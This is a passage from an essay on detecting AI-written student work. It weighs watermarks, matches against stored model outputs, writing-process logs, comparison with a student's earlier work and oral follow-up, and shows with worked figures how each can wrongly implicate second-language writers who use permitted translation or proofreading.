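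Ten early versions of the test found no sign of a watermark in a model that Anthropic says it watermarks. A redesigned version found a clear shift in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two older Claude models that Anthropic was not yet watermarking. However, Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the study's own rules. An open model without a watermark also shifted by about the same amount. The evidence for a watermark became stronger when Anthropic began watermarking the two older models and one of them developed the same shift without refusing any requests.

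If thousands of responses are barely enough to show whether a watermark exists, a student with one essay cannot check a positive result. The student depends on the company's detector, as with Turnitin. A panel can still ask the provider for more than a percentage. The watermark test has a defined statistic, so the provider could report the length of the text, the score, the threshold and the false positive rate at that threshold.

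### What a watermark shows

A positive result means that a marked model probably chose many of the words. The table applies the favoured-list test to a 300-token essay. It assumes that 25 per cent of the tokens a person chooses are favoured by chance, compared with 45 per cent of those the model chooses. These figures are invented, but the pattern in the table does not depend on them.

| What the model did | Tokens chosen by the model | Expected favoured tokens | $z$ |
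|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Corrected the grammar | 45 | 84 | 1.2 |
| Reworded most of the essay | 200 | 115 | 5.3 |
| Translated the student's draft | 300 | 135 | 8.0 |
| Wrote the essay from the question | 300 | 135 | 8.0 |

The test cannot separate the last two rows. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word, and that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could add the watermark to them. An essay that a student wrote in Korean and asked Claude to translate into English would also carry it.

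Lightly proofread text usually contains too few of the model's own choices for a watermark to be detected. Detection may also depend on how the software handles the user's text. SynthID-Text does not mark a choice if the same context has already occurred in the output. In an experiment on an open model, Desyatirikov extended this rule to contexts in the user's prompt, and passages that the model copied from the prompt came out unmarked. Whether Claude works this way is not public. But students who ask for proofreading often get more than corrections, as with ChatGPT-4o's versions of the ICNALE essays, so a learner may hand in a watermarked text without having asked for a rewrite.

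EU law does not require companies to mark AI translations, but they may still do so, and Claude's watermark applies to them. The May 2026 draft guidelines listed AI translation among the changes that companies must mark, according to the law firm Covington's summary. The final version, from July, exempts translation, along with grammar correction, spellchecking and minor polishing (European Commission, 2026). Companies must still mark summaries and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning.

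### Matching against stored outputs

A company that keeps its models' outputs could search them for a submitted essay. It might store the full text, or only a fingerprint, such as short codes computed from each run of words. Krishna and colleagues (2023) tested a search by meaning, which can find a text even after paraphrasing. With a store of 15 million outputs, it recognised 80 to 97 per cent of paraphrased outputs while wrongly matching 1 per cent of human texts.

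Plain English would not in itself cause a match with stored chatbot output, but short answers to common questions might. Thousands of people have presumably asked chatbots whether students should have part-time jobs, so the store will contain many ordinary sentences on the subject. A system that accepted a one-sentence match would wrongly implicate writers who rely on familiar phrases, but a match of several consecutive sentences is hard to explain by chance.

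Matching a text against a company's stored model outputs counts more heavily than a watermark against a student who only wanted corrections. If a learner pastes in an essay and asks the model to fix the grammar, the model returns nearly all of it unchanged, and the company stores the result as the model's output. The corrected essay would carry only a faint watermark but would match the stored output almost perfectly. Only the student's request could show that the essay existed before the model's output.

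A user's request to a chatbot is private, and so is the user's identity. The European Commission's guidelines accept logs and fingerprints as ways of making AI text detectable, but state that companies should not process information about a text's creator for this purpose and should delete any other personal data once it has been used for detection. A university could therefore learn that a text matched a log or fingerprint, but not what the student had asked the chatbot to do, unless the student chose to share the conversation. For a student who used a chatbot only to translate or correct a draft, that conversation, if they still have it, may be the best evidence available.

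Coverage is also limited because the code makes logging and fingerprinting optional, each company can search only its own records, and no company has a record of what students generate with models that run on their own computers.

### Records of the writing process

Google Docs and similar programs automatically save earlier versions of a document. A keystroke logger records every key press, deletion and pause with its time. Drafts cleared the student whom Turnitin had flagged at Johns Hopkins, and a record that builds up over several days is hard to fake. However, a student can retype a chatbot's essay from a second screen, so some researchers look for patterns that distinguish composing from copying.

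People compose differently in a second language than in their first. Chenoweth and Hayes (2001) asked 13 English-speaking students of French or German to write in both their first and second languages. The more experience the students had with a language, the more words they wrote between pauses and the less they revised. Because the same people wrote in both languages, differences between individuals cannot explain the result. Learners also leave the page more often to look things up. Gilquin and Laporte (2021) used a process corpus to study how learners use online writing tools. The Process Corpus of English in Education (Gilquin, 2022) stores learners' essays with keystroke logs and screen recordings. A keystroke log alone would show a lookup as a gap in the typing, whereas a screen recording shows whether the writer opened a dictionary or a chatbot.

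A classifier trained only on people writing in their first language could misclassify learners' writing because of their typing habits. Suppose that native speakers type about ten words at a time when composing and five when copying, because they keep glancing back at the source. If learners also type about five words at a time when composing, a classifier that relies on this measure will mistake their writing for copying. A classifier that relies on revisions would be less likely to do so, since learners revise a lot and copyists have little to revise. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the features, and developers need logs from learners at several proficiency levels to determine it.

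When a student drafts an essay in Korean and pastes a translation into an English document, that document's history shows the whole essay arriving at once, as it would if a chatbot had written it. The history of the Korean draft would show the argument taking shape. Universities that ask for drafts should accept them in any language, even if they have to pay someone to read them.

### Comparison with earlier work

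Comparing an essay with the same student's earlier work still depends on style, but it avoids measuring second-language writers against other people. However, learners' writing changes. Suppose learners on a degree course make an average of two fewer errors per 100 words after a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 9 per cent of honest learners would then improve by at least four errors per 100 words, so a drop of that size would be unremarkable. A marker used to native speakers, whose error rates hardly move in a year, would find it very surprising.

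The earlier work must also be similar in length and written under similar conditions, since a timed exam essay will contain more errors than coursework written with a dictionary. Tense errors did not decline with proficiency in Thewissen's ICLE essays, so their sudden disappearance from a student's work might deserve more attention than better spelling. LENS, which follows the same learners over time, could show how much change is normal.

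### Oral follow-up

An examiner who asks a student to explain an essay can find out whether the student understands the argument, whereas a watermark tests where the wording came from. The Korean student who used a translator should do well when questioned. A student who handed in a chatbot's essay without reading it closely should not, although a determined cheat can study the text beforehand.

The result of an interview also depends on how well the student speaks English. A learner can spend an hour on a written sentence and look up every word, but in an interview they have only seconds to answer and may be unable to recall a word they used correctly on paper. Götz's interviews show that learners who have never stayed in an English-speaking country hesitate more, so hesitation is weak evidence of who wrote an essay. Suppose that 80 per cent of students who did not write their essays answer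 badly, compared with 5 per cent of honest native speakers and 30 per cent of honest second-language writers. Students who did not write their essays are then 16 times as likely to answer badly as honest native speakers, but less than three times as likely as honest second-language writers.

Examiners can narrow the gap by asking about the argument and sources instead of individual word choices, giving the questions in advance, and allowing notes or an interpreter. Interviewing every student, or a random sample, without seeing a detector's score first also helps.

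### Permitted help

Suppose that a watermark detector has the same accuracy for everyone. It finds 80 per cent of the essays whose words a model chose and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A university allows students to translate their own drafts with a chatbot but not to have it write for them. In each group of 1,000 students, 100 break the rule, and 300 of the second-language writers use permitted translation:

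| | Second-language writers | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays written by the model (forbidden) | 100 | 100 |
| Students' own drafts, translated by the model (permitted) | 300 | 0 |
| Essays written without a model | 600 | 900 |
| Essays flagged | 326 | 89 |
| Share of flagged essays that broke the rule | 25% | 90% |

The detector makes no more technical errors on second-language writers than on native speakers, yet a panel that treated every flag as misconduct would be wrong about three quarters of the second-language writers it accused. A fairer test cannot prevent this, because the detector is right that a model chose the words, and the university has to decide whether that matters.

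Rules on translation may vary between courses. In an English course, the essay is meant to test the student's own English, so a teacher can reasonably forbid translation. A history department that wants to assess an argument might allow it and ask students to submit the first-language draft with the English version. If teachers set these rules in advance, students would know before writing which help is allowed and which files to keep.
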